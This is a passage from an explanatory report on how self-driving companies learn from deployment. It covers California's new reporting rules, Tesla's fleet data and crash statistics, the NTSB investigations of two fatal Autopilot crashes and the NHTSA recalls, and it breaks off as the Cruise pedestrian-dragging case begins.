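The new testing rules, set out in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, replace the annual count with several kinds of report:

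- **System failures.** Companies report each time a test driver takes over because of a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. Entries give the time, coordinates and cause.
- **Immobilisations.** Companies testing driverless cars report those that get stuck, for how long, and whether they blocked an emergency vehicle, sat on rail tracks or stopped near other stuck cars from the same fleet.
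- **Hard braking.** A report is due when a car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.
- **Miles.** Companies report each car's autonomous miles every month, with driverless testing listed separately.
- **Crashes.** Companies send the DMV the full reports they owe NHTSA under its Standing General Order, and must continue even if NHTSA withdraws the order.

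The reports on failures, immobilisations, braking and miles became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect. Companies must report system failures regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened, so Company A could no longer use simulations to justify leaving them out. Somebody still has to decide whether a takeover was a response to a malfunction or a precaution, and precautionary takeovers no longer appear in any public record.

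Identifying hard braking requires less judgement because the car's instruments can measure it. But fewer hard stops could mean that the car anticipates trouble better or that it fails to brake when it should, so interpreting the figure also requires the crash reports.

The rules also make companies test in stages, first with a safety driver and then without one, before they apply to deploy. Each stage requires 50,000 miles for ordinary cars, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). That mileage proves little by itself because, by the rule of three, a car with no crash in 50,000 miles could still average one every 17,000. Companies must therefore also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

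Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can demand information about an incident and suspend a testing permit if the company fails to answer.

The DMV can also restrict a permit without suspending it, by cutting the fleet's size, hours or operating domain, or by requiring a human in the car. If it finds an imminent hazard, the restriction applies at once, as when it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026. To have a restriction lifted, a company must submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

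## Tesla: collecting data from customers' cars

California did not count takeovers by Tesla's customers, but Tesla could record them itself. The company has built much of its driving software using what customers' cars' sensors record and what the drivers do. At first, the fleet helped Tesla list harmless objects along the road. Later, it supplied the video Tesla uses to train its neural networks.

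### A list of harmless objects

In September 2016, Tesla announced an update that would let a car brake based on radar alone. Metal reflects radar strongly, and Fortune (2016) reported Tesla's warning that the bottom of a soda can "can appear to be a large and dangerous object". Overhead signs and bridges were also a problem. Tesla explained in the announcement, reprinted in Tech Insider's *Upgrading Autopilot*, that map data and GPS height were too inaccurate to show whether the car would pass underneath.

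Tesla planned to solve this with fleet learning:

1. At first, cars with the new software would only note where the radar detected signs, bridges and other stationary objects.
2. Each car's computer would work out when it would have braked, compare that with what the driver did, and send the result to Tesla.
3. If several cars drove safely past an object, with Autopilot on or off, Tesla would add its location to a "whitelist" of harmless objects.
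4. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, cars would begin to brake mildly on radar evidence, even if the camera had noticed nothing.

This comes close to Musk's claim that when one car learns something, they all do, since a few cars passing under a bridge could keep later cars from stopping for it by mistake. But the fleet learned only a list of places, not what a bridge looks like, so a new bridge would be unknown until enough cars had passed under it.

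The drivers supplied the right answers just by driving. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith said Tesla was "making use of its customers as trainers" (Stanford CIS, *Tesla Will Update Autopilot Technology To Emphasize Radar Images Over Cameras*).

### Shadow mode

The first two steps of the radar plan are an example of shadow mode, in which a company tests new software on real roads without letting it steer or brake. A person or other software drives the car, and the company compares what the new software would have done with what the driver did.

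When the software and the driver disagree, either may be wrong. A driver who doesn't brake may have seen that the road was clear or may have been looking at a phone. Tesla's rule that several cars had to pass an object reduced this problem, but only for objects that stay in one place.

Shadow mode also hides errors that build up. Suppose the new software would let a car drift 10 centimetres to the left every second. A human driver keeps the real car in the middle of the lane, so the software starts each second from there and its error always looks small. If the software were steering, the car would be a metre off centre after ten seconds. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* makes a related objection to testing on replayed recordings, in which the surrounding traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions". Waymo prefers simulations in which the other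 cars react.

### The data engine

Between 2019 and 2021, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on AI, gave several talks about a routine he called the data engine:

1. Engineers choose a situation that the software handles badly and write a trigger, a condition that tells a car to save what its cameras are recording.
2. When the trigger fires in a customer's car, the car uploads a short clip.
3. People or software label the clip, marking what is in it and where.
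4. Engineers add the labelled clips to the training data and retrain the network.
5. Tesla runs the new network in shadow mode and collects the cases it still gets wrong.
6. When the results are good enough, Tesla releases the network to customers.

One of his examples was partly hidden stop signs. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, engineers saw that the boxes the software drew around these signs flickered as it kept finding and losing them. They trained a detector for hidden stop signs on the images they already had, then sent it to the fleet to collect similar images. The cars sent back tens of thousands. Engineers used them to improve the software and added the result to HydraNet, which combined the output of 48 neural networks into one labelled view of the road.

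A rough calculation shows why the size of the fleet matters. Suppose a car passes a badly hidden stop sign once every 1,000 miles, and Tesla wants 30,000 examples. The 100-car test fleet in RAND's calculation covers 60,000 miles a day, so it would need 500 days to collect them. If 500,000 customers each drive 30 miles a day, they cover 15 million miles and pass 15,000 such signs daily, so they would need two days.

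But the search depends on the detector, which finds signs that resemble the ones engineers already had. If it misses a sign completely, the car sends nothing. A large fleet is therefore very good at collecting examples of a known problem but less good at revealing problems nobody has written a trigger for. A general trigger, such as the driver braking hard, can catch some of these.

By 2021, Karpathy was citing more than 1.5 petabytes (1.5 million gigabytes) of training video when he explained why Tesla was dropping radar, the sensor it had promoted five years earlier. Cameras are cheap enough to put in every car Tesla sells. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* describes the strategy as a bet that a mountain of video from customers would bring full autonomy sooner than the smaller amounts of lidar data that rivals collected with a few well-equipped cars. (Lidar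 measures distance with laser light.)

### From many networks to one

Tesla moved to a network trained end to end with version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached customers in 2024. Such a network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Engineers no longer have to define every intermediate step, such as finding the stop sign, working out which lane it applies to and deciding where to stop, because the network can learn the whole sequence from recordings of people driving.

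The change makes it harder to trace a failure to its cause. In the older system, engineers could see the box around a stop sign flicker and conclude that the car had trouble detecting the sign. If an end-to-end network drives through a stop sign, it may have failed to detect the sign, assigned it to another lane or copied drivers who roll through. Engineers can also train the network to display what it detects, but the display may not show what determined the steering.

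Engineers also correct faults less directly. They typically add examples of the right behaviour and retrain, which adjusts the same network that handles everything else. Tesla therefore has to test each new version on many old situations as well as the new one. Bishop and Bloomfield's assumption that removing one fault doesn't affect the others is least likely to hold for this kind of system.

Waymo argues that purely end-to-end systems risk "black box failures". It has moved from many specialised models to a few large ones, but a separate safety layer checks each path the driving software proposes and can reject it. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* adds that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour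 a company with its long head start.

### What a supervised mile teaches

A customer's takeover, like a test driver's, shows where a person became uneasy but not what would have happened if they hadn't intervened. The car might have stopped by itself a moment later or hit someone, and simulation can only suggest which.

Attentive drivers also keep the software from encountering some situations. A driver who sees a fire hose across the road two blocks ahead may turn onto another street, so the software never has to deal with the hose.

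Tesla's published crash rate therefore describes the software and the driver together. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports Tesla's figures for North America over the twelve months before its October 2026 update. Cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) drove 9.48 billion miles and had 1,579 major collisions, or one per 6 million miles. A collision counts as major if it sets off an airbag or another restraint.

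Leaving aside crashes that other road users cause, the rate of major collisions is

e × m

where e is the rate at which the software makes errors that would cause a major collision if nobody stepped in, and m is the share of those errors that the driver fails to catch. If drivers miss one error in ten, a collision every 6 million miles implies a dangerous error every 600,000 miles. That is close to the rate at which, by Tesla's estimate, average American drivers have major collisions. If drivers miss only one in a thousand, the software makes a dangerous error every 6,000 miles and would crash about 110 times as often as an average driver if left alone. The published figure fits both cases, and Tesla does not publish the data on takeovers that would help to tell them apart.

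The figure needs careful reading even as a measure of supervised driving. Tesla says these cars go nine times as far between major collisions as the average American driver. But they go only about three times as far as Teslas that people drive by hand with automatic emergency braking and similar aids, which go 2 million miles between major collisions. Tesla calls this comparison within its own fleet "the most direct and statistically valid". The ninefold figure may also compare different kinds of crash, because Tesla estimates the American average from crashes in which at least one car needed towing, which can happen without an airbag going off.

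The threefold figure has a weakness too, because drivers choose when to use the system. If they switch it off in fog or heavy traffic, the hardest miles count as manual driving. Tesla attributes a crash to the software if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. This captures most last-moment takeovers, but if the driver took over six seconds before impact, the crash counts as manual driving.

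Critics also dispute the trend. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 950 crashes in which airbags deployed in NHTSA's data on Tesla's driver assistance for January to September 2026. These crashes rose 186% off highways and 160% on highways from a year earlier, which Motorhead argues is faster than the mileage grew. Tesla's own figures improved in 2026, from one major collision per 5.3 million miles in May to one per 6 million in October. City driving may explain part of the disagreement, since its share of the miles rose from 36% to 42% in a year.

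### Volume against driverless experience

Tesla's counter of supervised miles passed 18 billion on 24 November 2026, with 7.17 billion of them in cities. The last billion took a little over three weeks, according to Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*. The total covers several years and includes miles driven on software that Tesla has since replaced, so it is a poor measure of the current version's safety.

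Musk has treated such totals as thresholds. His figure was 6 billion miles in 2016, and he later said that safe driving without supervision would require about 10 billion. Tesla passed that total in early May 2026, according to Sina Auto's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026). In November, after another 8 billion miles, customers still had to supervise their cars.

Waymo disagrees that a large volume of data from customers' cars is enough. It argues that there is "no substitute" for driverless miles, and it calls the strategy of improving driver assistance until it can drive alone a "false summit". It says that a system driving with nobody in the driver's seat encounters situations that humans or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over".

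Each company's theory favours the kind of mile it has most of. Waymo leads in driverless miles, and a rule counting only those miles would hold back its rivals. Tesla sells its software to the customers who supply its miles. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Musk's pay package, worth up to $1 trillion, includes targets of 10 million active Full Self-Driving subscriptions and a million robotaxis.

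Supervised miles provide examples of rare scenes and how people handle them. They can also quickly show how well software and driver together perform a common manoeuvre. Tesla's *Article 39* draws on 513 million lane changes in North America. Measuring how often the software fails on its own requires driverless miles, and even those are evidence mainly about the roads where the cars drove them. Waymo had well over 200 million driverless miles when its cars drove into closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026, but it had opened freeways to passengers only the year before. The Los Angeles Times notes that Waymo had already paused freeway service in May over construction sites.

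### The robotaxi service

Tesla's robotaxi service is a test of whether software that learned from supervised driving can drive without supervision. It opened in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The monitor had a switch to stop the car.

In October 2025, Tesla said the cars had covered 250,000 miles. The electric-car news site Electrek divided this by the four crashes then on record and got one crash per 62,500 miles. By February 2026, there were 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000. By Electrek's count, Waymo had one crash per 98,600 miles, with nobody aboard to stop the car. These comparisons are rough because the reports include slight bumps and crashes that other drivers caused.

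Rides without a monitor began in January 2026 in "a few" cars, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). By late July, Tesla claimed 380,000 such miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. The total reached 1 million miles in early September and 3.1 million by 18 October, two-thirds of it in Austin. On 24 November, Tesla's counter passed 6 million.

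Eight days later the company announced 10 million "autonomous miles". Kothari could not establish whether this included driving with monitors, but it probably did. The counter had been rising by about 80,000 miles a day since late October, and it would have had to rise by about 500,000 a day to reach 10 million so soon.

Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* examined the safety report that Tesla published with the October figure. The report listed no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimated that, over the same distance, human drivers would have caused 9.1 crashes with injuries, 4.1 with airbag deployments and 0.52 with a pedestrian or cyclist.

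If those estimates are right, a human driver would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance (e^(−9.1)) of causing no injury crashes, so luck is a poor explanation for that zero. For pedestrians and cyclists the chance is 59% (e^(−0.52)), so that zero is almost no evidence of safer driving. The injury result also depends on how Tesla defines an injury crash. Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact, and it left out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September crash report from Dallas in which a robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger said they had sought medical care. If no monitor was aboard, that ride falls within the period for which Tesla reports zero injuries.

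By November, NHTSA's database held 43 reports of crashes involving Tesla robotaxis. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months*, which reports Electrek's analysis. These cars mostly drive slowly in limited areas and stay off highways, so the reports contain little information about driving at higher speeds.

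Tesla's remote staff also do some of the driving. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* describes five collisions after a remote operator took control, including one with a metal fence at 8 mph and one with a construction barrier at 9 mph. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff advise its cars and had not driven them in service.

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a reliable crash rate from these figures. The 43 reports cover cars with and without monitors, but the 3.1 million miles cover only cars without them. Tesla has published no running total for monitored driving, and it doesn't disclose how often monitors or remote operators step in. Crashes that monitors prevented therefore don't appear in any public figure, and a low crash count could reflect good software or frequent intervention by staff.

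### The Cybercab and the federal investigation

Tesla launched the Cybercab in Austin on the evening of 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next day. The investigation covers about 1,000 vehicles, although only 45 had been registered in Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026). NHTSA is examining how Tesla certified a car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and whether the company assumed that some federal safety standards did not apply.

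A manufacturer can apply for an exemption from the standards to deploy up to 2,500 such vehicles a year. Tesla had not applied for one, and its engineering chief, Lars Moravy, has said the limit would not affect the Cybercab. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, sees no reasonable interpretation under which the car complies, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. Whether it complies depends mostly on the law and on hardware that a software update cannot add, such as the missing brake pedal.

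Within about two months of the launch, NHTSA's database listed eight Cybercab crashes. Four involved the robotaxi service, all at 5 mph or less and without reported injuries. The other four happened in September while human test drivers supervised Tesla's driver assistance. Two of those caused minor injuries, and another was a collision with a car at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for the Cybercab because Tesla doesn't separate the Cybercab's miles from the Model Y's and leaves the test cars out of its published mileage.

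### Learning inside a company

Tesla withheld its descriptions of the four test crashes as confidential business information. Without a description, outsiders cannot tell whether a car drove into something or was hit while standing still. In early 2026 Tesla was also withholding the descriptions of all its robotaxi crashes, according to EVXL, while Waymo's reports usually explained how each crash happened. Tesla has since released some accounts of robotaxi crashes.

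Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, used the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla on Autopilot as his main case in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* (2018). He distinguished the learning in a company's algorithms from social learning, in which regulators, researchers and the public come to understand a technology and decide how to govern it. He argued that people should ask who is learning, what they are learning and how, because a company can improve its software while everyone else learns little from its failures.

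The distinction matters for making cars safe through deployment because the public shares the risk. Tesla's engineers can study the Philadelphia crash and change the software in every Tesla. But another carmaker cannot check whether its own cars would make the same mistake, and a city deciding whether to welcome the Cybercab cannot tell whether the software caused the crash. Tesla has a commercial interest in keeping technical details from competitors, but a short account of what the vehicles did, like those in Waymo's reports, would reveal little about how its network works.

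## Tesla: the same crash twice, and the recalls that followed

In the 2016 crash that Stilgoe studied, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck crossing its path near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had almost three years to learn from that crash before March 2019, when another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, and the Tesla's driver again died.

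The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated both crashes. It finds the causes of transport accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot force anyone to make them.

### Williston, May 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a four-lane highway in front of a Model S travelling at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof. The truck driver should have given way. Investigators estimated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds, but neither the Tesla nor its driver braked.

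NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the trip from the car's records. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. The car displayed seven messages to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime. The driver always responded before the second, louder chime.

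The records contain no sign that the car identified the truck. The car's emergency braking could respond to a vehicle ahead in the same lane, but Tesla had not designed it for crossing traffic. Other manufacturers' systems had the same limit at the time.

Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, where traffic enters and leaves by ramps. The software did not enforce this. Autosteer would not start unless the driver was wearing a seat belt, and its speed was capped on some roads, but it was available wherever the car could detect lane markings, including on roads with ordinary junctions, such as the highway near Williston.

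The NTSB blamed the crash on the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the Tesla driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla advised against. Christopher Hart, a board member, pointed out that very few owners read the manual. He wanted the software to enforce the limits on its use.

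### Warnings and recommendations

On 23 September 2016, before the NTSB had finished its investigation, Tesla updated the whole fleet to version 8 of its software, the release that also began the radar plan. Above 45 mph, the first hands-off warning now came after two minutes, or three if the car was following another vehicle, instead of after one to five minutes. A driver who needed three warnings lost Autosteer for an hour or until the next restart.

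In January 2017, NHTSA closed its own investigation of 43,781 cars without finding a defect. The emergency braking had worked as designed, but the design did not cover trucks crossing the car's path.

The NTSB saw the matter differently. In September 2017, it made two recommendations to Tesla and five other manufacturers of Level 2 systems:

- Limit the systems to the conditions for which they were designed.
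- Find a better way to tell whether the driver is paying attention, because a hand on the wheel does not show where the driver is looking.

It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that manufacturers had built in the first of these safeguards. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so but would act if it found a pattern of defects. The other five manufacturers described what they were doing or planning. By January 2020, Tesla had not officially responded to either recommendation, although it had given the NTSB a diagram of its new warning times.

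### Delray Beach, March 2019

Just before dawn on 1 March 2019, a truck pulled out of a farm driveway to cross a divided highway in Delray Beach. It slowed at the stop sign but did not stop. A Model 3 was approaching at 69 mph, and its driver had turned on Autosteer less than ten seconds earlier. The table compares the two crashes, using NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* for the second.

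| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed (limit) | 74 mph (65) | 69 mph (55) |
| Hands on the wheel | Detected for 25 seconds in 37 minutes | None detected in the last 7.7 seconds |
| First hands-off warning due | After 1 to 5 minutes | After about 25 seconds |
| What the system detected | No record that it identified the truck | Cameras tracked the truck inconsistently, and the radar never confirmed it |
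| Braking by car or driver | None | None |

Emergency braking on the Model 3 required the camera and the radar to detect the same obstacle. In 2016, Tesla had planned to let cars brake on radar alone, but the car in Delray Beach still needed both. Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed the system to react to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed.

The highway had 34 junctions and driveways along five miles, so it was outside the conditions Tesla's manual described. The NTSB again blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation. This time it also found that Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot could be used and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check for such limits had contributed to the crash.

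When Tesla responded publicly to the Williston crash in June 2016, it claimed just over 130 million Autopilot miles. In May 2019, after the NTSB's preliminary report on the Delray Beach crash, it claimed more than a billion. By Tesla's figures, customers drove roughly 900 million more miles on Autopilot between the two statements, and the system still did not brake for a truck crossing a highway.

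### The step that failed

Most of the learning loop worked after Williston, but its weak point was the choice of correction. Tesla had the car's records, the NTSB identified the causes, and Tesla sent a correction to every car within five months.

Under Version 8's rules, the Williston driver would probably have lost Autosteer before he reached the truck, because he set off six chimes in one trip. But no limit on repeated warnings could have helped the Delray Beach driver, who crashed before he received any warning. Tesla had by then cut the time before the first warning at his speed to about 25 seconds. A United Nations rule for Europe that the NTSB cited in 2017 would have required a warning after 15 seconds, but even that would have been too late. Restricting Autosteer to roads without crossing traffic would have left both men steering for themselves.

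This suggests that Tesla had the information it needed to limit Autopilot and chose not to. The NTSB had recommended the limit almost 18 months before the Delray Beach crash, and Tesla's cars already used map data to classify roads. On the Williston driver's trip, the software treated one road as "non-preferred" and held the car to 5 mph over the speed limit, then treated the crash highway as "preferred" and would have allowed 90 mph. Tesla could have used the same kind of data to make Autosteer unavailable on some roads. Better driver monitoring also existed in Cadillac's 2018 CT6, which used an infrared camera to track the driver's head.

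But the decision does not fully explain the crashes, because the cars also failed to recognise the trucks, and recognising them was a hard technical problem for the whole industry. Tesla could have used its data engine to collect clips of crossing trucks, and a better detector might have prevented both crashes without any limit on where Autosteer worked. A camera watching the driver might not have been enough to prevent the Delray Beach crash, because the truck began to cross only about four seconds before the impact.

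Many customers used Autosteer on ordinary highways, and if it helped attentive drivers there, a limit would also have taken that benefit away. Tesla was free to make this trade-off because NHTSA had found no defect.

Fleet learning could help Tesla with the technical problem, but more miles could not settle whether Tesla should let drivers use Autosteer on highways with junctions. As long as Tesla considered using it there the driver's choice, its engineers had no fault in the software to correct.

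### Tesla's defence

During the NTSB's investigation of a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, Tesla wrote that operating domains do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It also maintained that Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads if the driver stayed attentive.

The NTSB partly agreed, since it found that an attentive driver could have avoided either crash. But it also cited research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation. A company that sells such a system to hundreds of thousands of people can expect some of them to stop watching the road, even if it can't predict which ones. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a different Autopilot crash in 2019. In February 2026, a federal judge upheld the verdict of about $243 million.

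Tesla's other argument is that its cars crash less per mile. In June 2016, it noted that the Williston crash caused the first known death in just over 130 million Autopilot miles, compared with one death every 94 million miles for all American vehicles. But Autopilot's true rate could have been as high as 3.6 deaths per 100 million miles (using the bound for a single event, 4.7/T), more than three times the national average.

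In 2019, Tesla claimed that attentive drivers who used Autopilot properly were safer than drivers without it. The claim doesn't cover inattentive drivers, and the NTSB found that the drivers in both crashes were inattentive.

A low average death rate can also hide a high rate on some roads. Suppose customers drive 900 million Autopilot miles on freeways and 100 million on highways with junctions, and three people die on each kind of road. The overall rate is 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the national average. On the highways with junctions it is 3 per 100 million, nearly three times the average. A low overall rate therefore cannot show that Tesla was right to allow Autopilot on those highways. Showing that would require comparing Autopilot with manual driving on the same kind of road.

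The NTSB recommended in 2017 that NHTSA require manufacturers to report the miles people drive with these systems on. The Standing General Order did not require this. In July 2026, NHTSA did ask Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, as part of a single investigation (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The request covers only the period since July 2024 and does not include the type of road.

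### The recall of two million cars

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot again in August 2021, after 11 crashes at emergency scenes with warning lights, flares or cones. In June 2022, it upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that often comes before a recall. It published its findings in April 2024 in *Autopilot System Driver Controls*.

Investigators reviewed 956 crashes. They set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The other 467 fell into three groups:

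- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to avoid or at least to brake for.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched Autosteer off by accident.

In 78 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react but did not brake or steer away, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes, with 14 deaths, in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot appeared to play a part. It concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving, which created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. The NTSB had reached much the same conclusion in 2017 after investigating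 one crash.

NHTSA discussed these findings with Tesla in late 2023, and on 12 December Tesla filed a software recall covering 2,031,220 cars. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily, as the technology site Digital Trends explains in *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The update made visual alerts more prominent, made Autosteer easier to switch on and off, added checks on the driver, and let the car suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. None of these changes confined Autosteer to limited-access roads, and more prominent alerts would not have helped in Delray Beach, where no alert was due.

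On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query, as it later did over Waymo's school-bus fix. The agency's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update, none with reported injuries, and raises concerns from the agency's own tests of updated cars. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had released related improvements outside the recall. The query appears to be still open, as Digital Trends' timeline to October 2026 lists no outcome.

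### Full Self-Driving, 2022 to 2026

Full Self-Driving is a separate product that also handles city streets, and it has its own series of recalls and investigations.

| Date | Action | Cars covered | State in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2022 | Recall over rolling through stop signs | 53,822 | Tesla removed the feature by update |
| February 2023 | Recall over unsafe driving at intersections and speeding | 362,758 | Tesla updated the software |
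| October 2024 | Investigation of crashes in poor visibility | 2,410,002, later 3,203,754 | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| October 2025 | Investigation of traffic violations | 2,882,566 | No published outcome found |

The rolling stops were another product decision. Tesla had programmed the cars to pass through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph when they detected no other traffic nearby. Its engineers did not need more data to find the cause, and they could correct the behavior by disabling the feature.

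Tesla's software is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired its cameras and to warn the driver. By March 2026, NHTSA's investigation of poor visibility had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the software may have failed to do this. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the car warned the driver either immediately before the impact or not at all.

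The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not report it to NHTSA until 27 June 2024. It began developing an update the next day, seven months after the crash. Tesla later estimated that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, so the agency suspects that there were more. Even with millions of cars sending it data, Tesla may therefore have missed some of the crashes it most needed to learn from.

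The agency is also examining Tesla's decision to remove radar in 2021. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The document is not public, and its title does not show whether Tesla's engineers thought radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. NHTSA's upgrade of the case makes a recall more likely, and Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes such an upgrade as the step that typically comes before a recall.

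The other investigation began with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most involved cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Several happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. If that correction applied only to Joppa, it would have the same limits as the 2016 whitelist.

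Some reports described cars going straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane, a behaviour Tesla's 2023 recall had covered. Between the recall and these reports, Tesla had moved to its end-to-end network, and a correction to the old software would not necessarily carry over to the new one. NHTSA has not established that this is why the behaviour reappeared, and the 2023 correction may never have fully worked.

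In October 2026, NHTSA also began considering a petition alleging that robotaxis were speeding in school zones. The petition covered about 1,000 cars, and NHTSA had not yet opened a formal investigation, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026).

Driver attention also remains a problem. Since 2024, Tesla has mainly used a cabin camera to check whether drivers are watching the road, which is closer to what the NTSB recommended in 2017. But according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not work in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. According to Digital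 Trends, investigators had not confirmed that the system was active, and the car's data logs may show whether it was.

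## Cruise: the pedestrian dragged in October 2023 and what followed

Investigators could attribute part of the blame for the Tesla crashes to a driver who had stopped watching the road, but Cruise's robotaxis had nobody in the driver's seat. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise had a software correction within a month, but by then California had suspended the company's permits, partly because it had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise never reopened its driverless service.

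Most of what the public knows about the crash comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise's staff knew and what they told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Cruise (2024) published both in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, after blacking out parts of Exponent's report. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two reports' timelines and disagreed with several of their conclusions.

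### Warnings before the crash

Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. It reported far fewer disengagements per mile than Waymo, and in April 2023 it claimed that over its first million driverless miles, its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in comparable conditions. A million miles can support a claim about minor collisions, which are common, but it is too little, by RAND's arithmetic, to show that a fleet matches human drivers on injuries.

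In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus. Cruise found that its software could mispredict how such vehicles move, and it had updated every affected car by 25 March, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*. The company reported the recall on 4 April, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2023), and stated that the fault had caused no other collisions. The learning loop worked here much as advocates of deployment-driven safety describe, with one minor crash leading engineers to correct a fault in every affected car within days.

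Koopman also describes numerous incidents in which Cruise's cars obstructed emergency crews or held up traffic, which led to contentious public hearings. In August 2023, a week after the Public Utilities Commission gave Cruise another approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine and the car's passenger was hurt. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Koopman considers the obstruction of emergency crews ample warning that Cruise had removed safety drivers too early.

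### The crash, second by second

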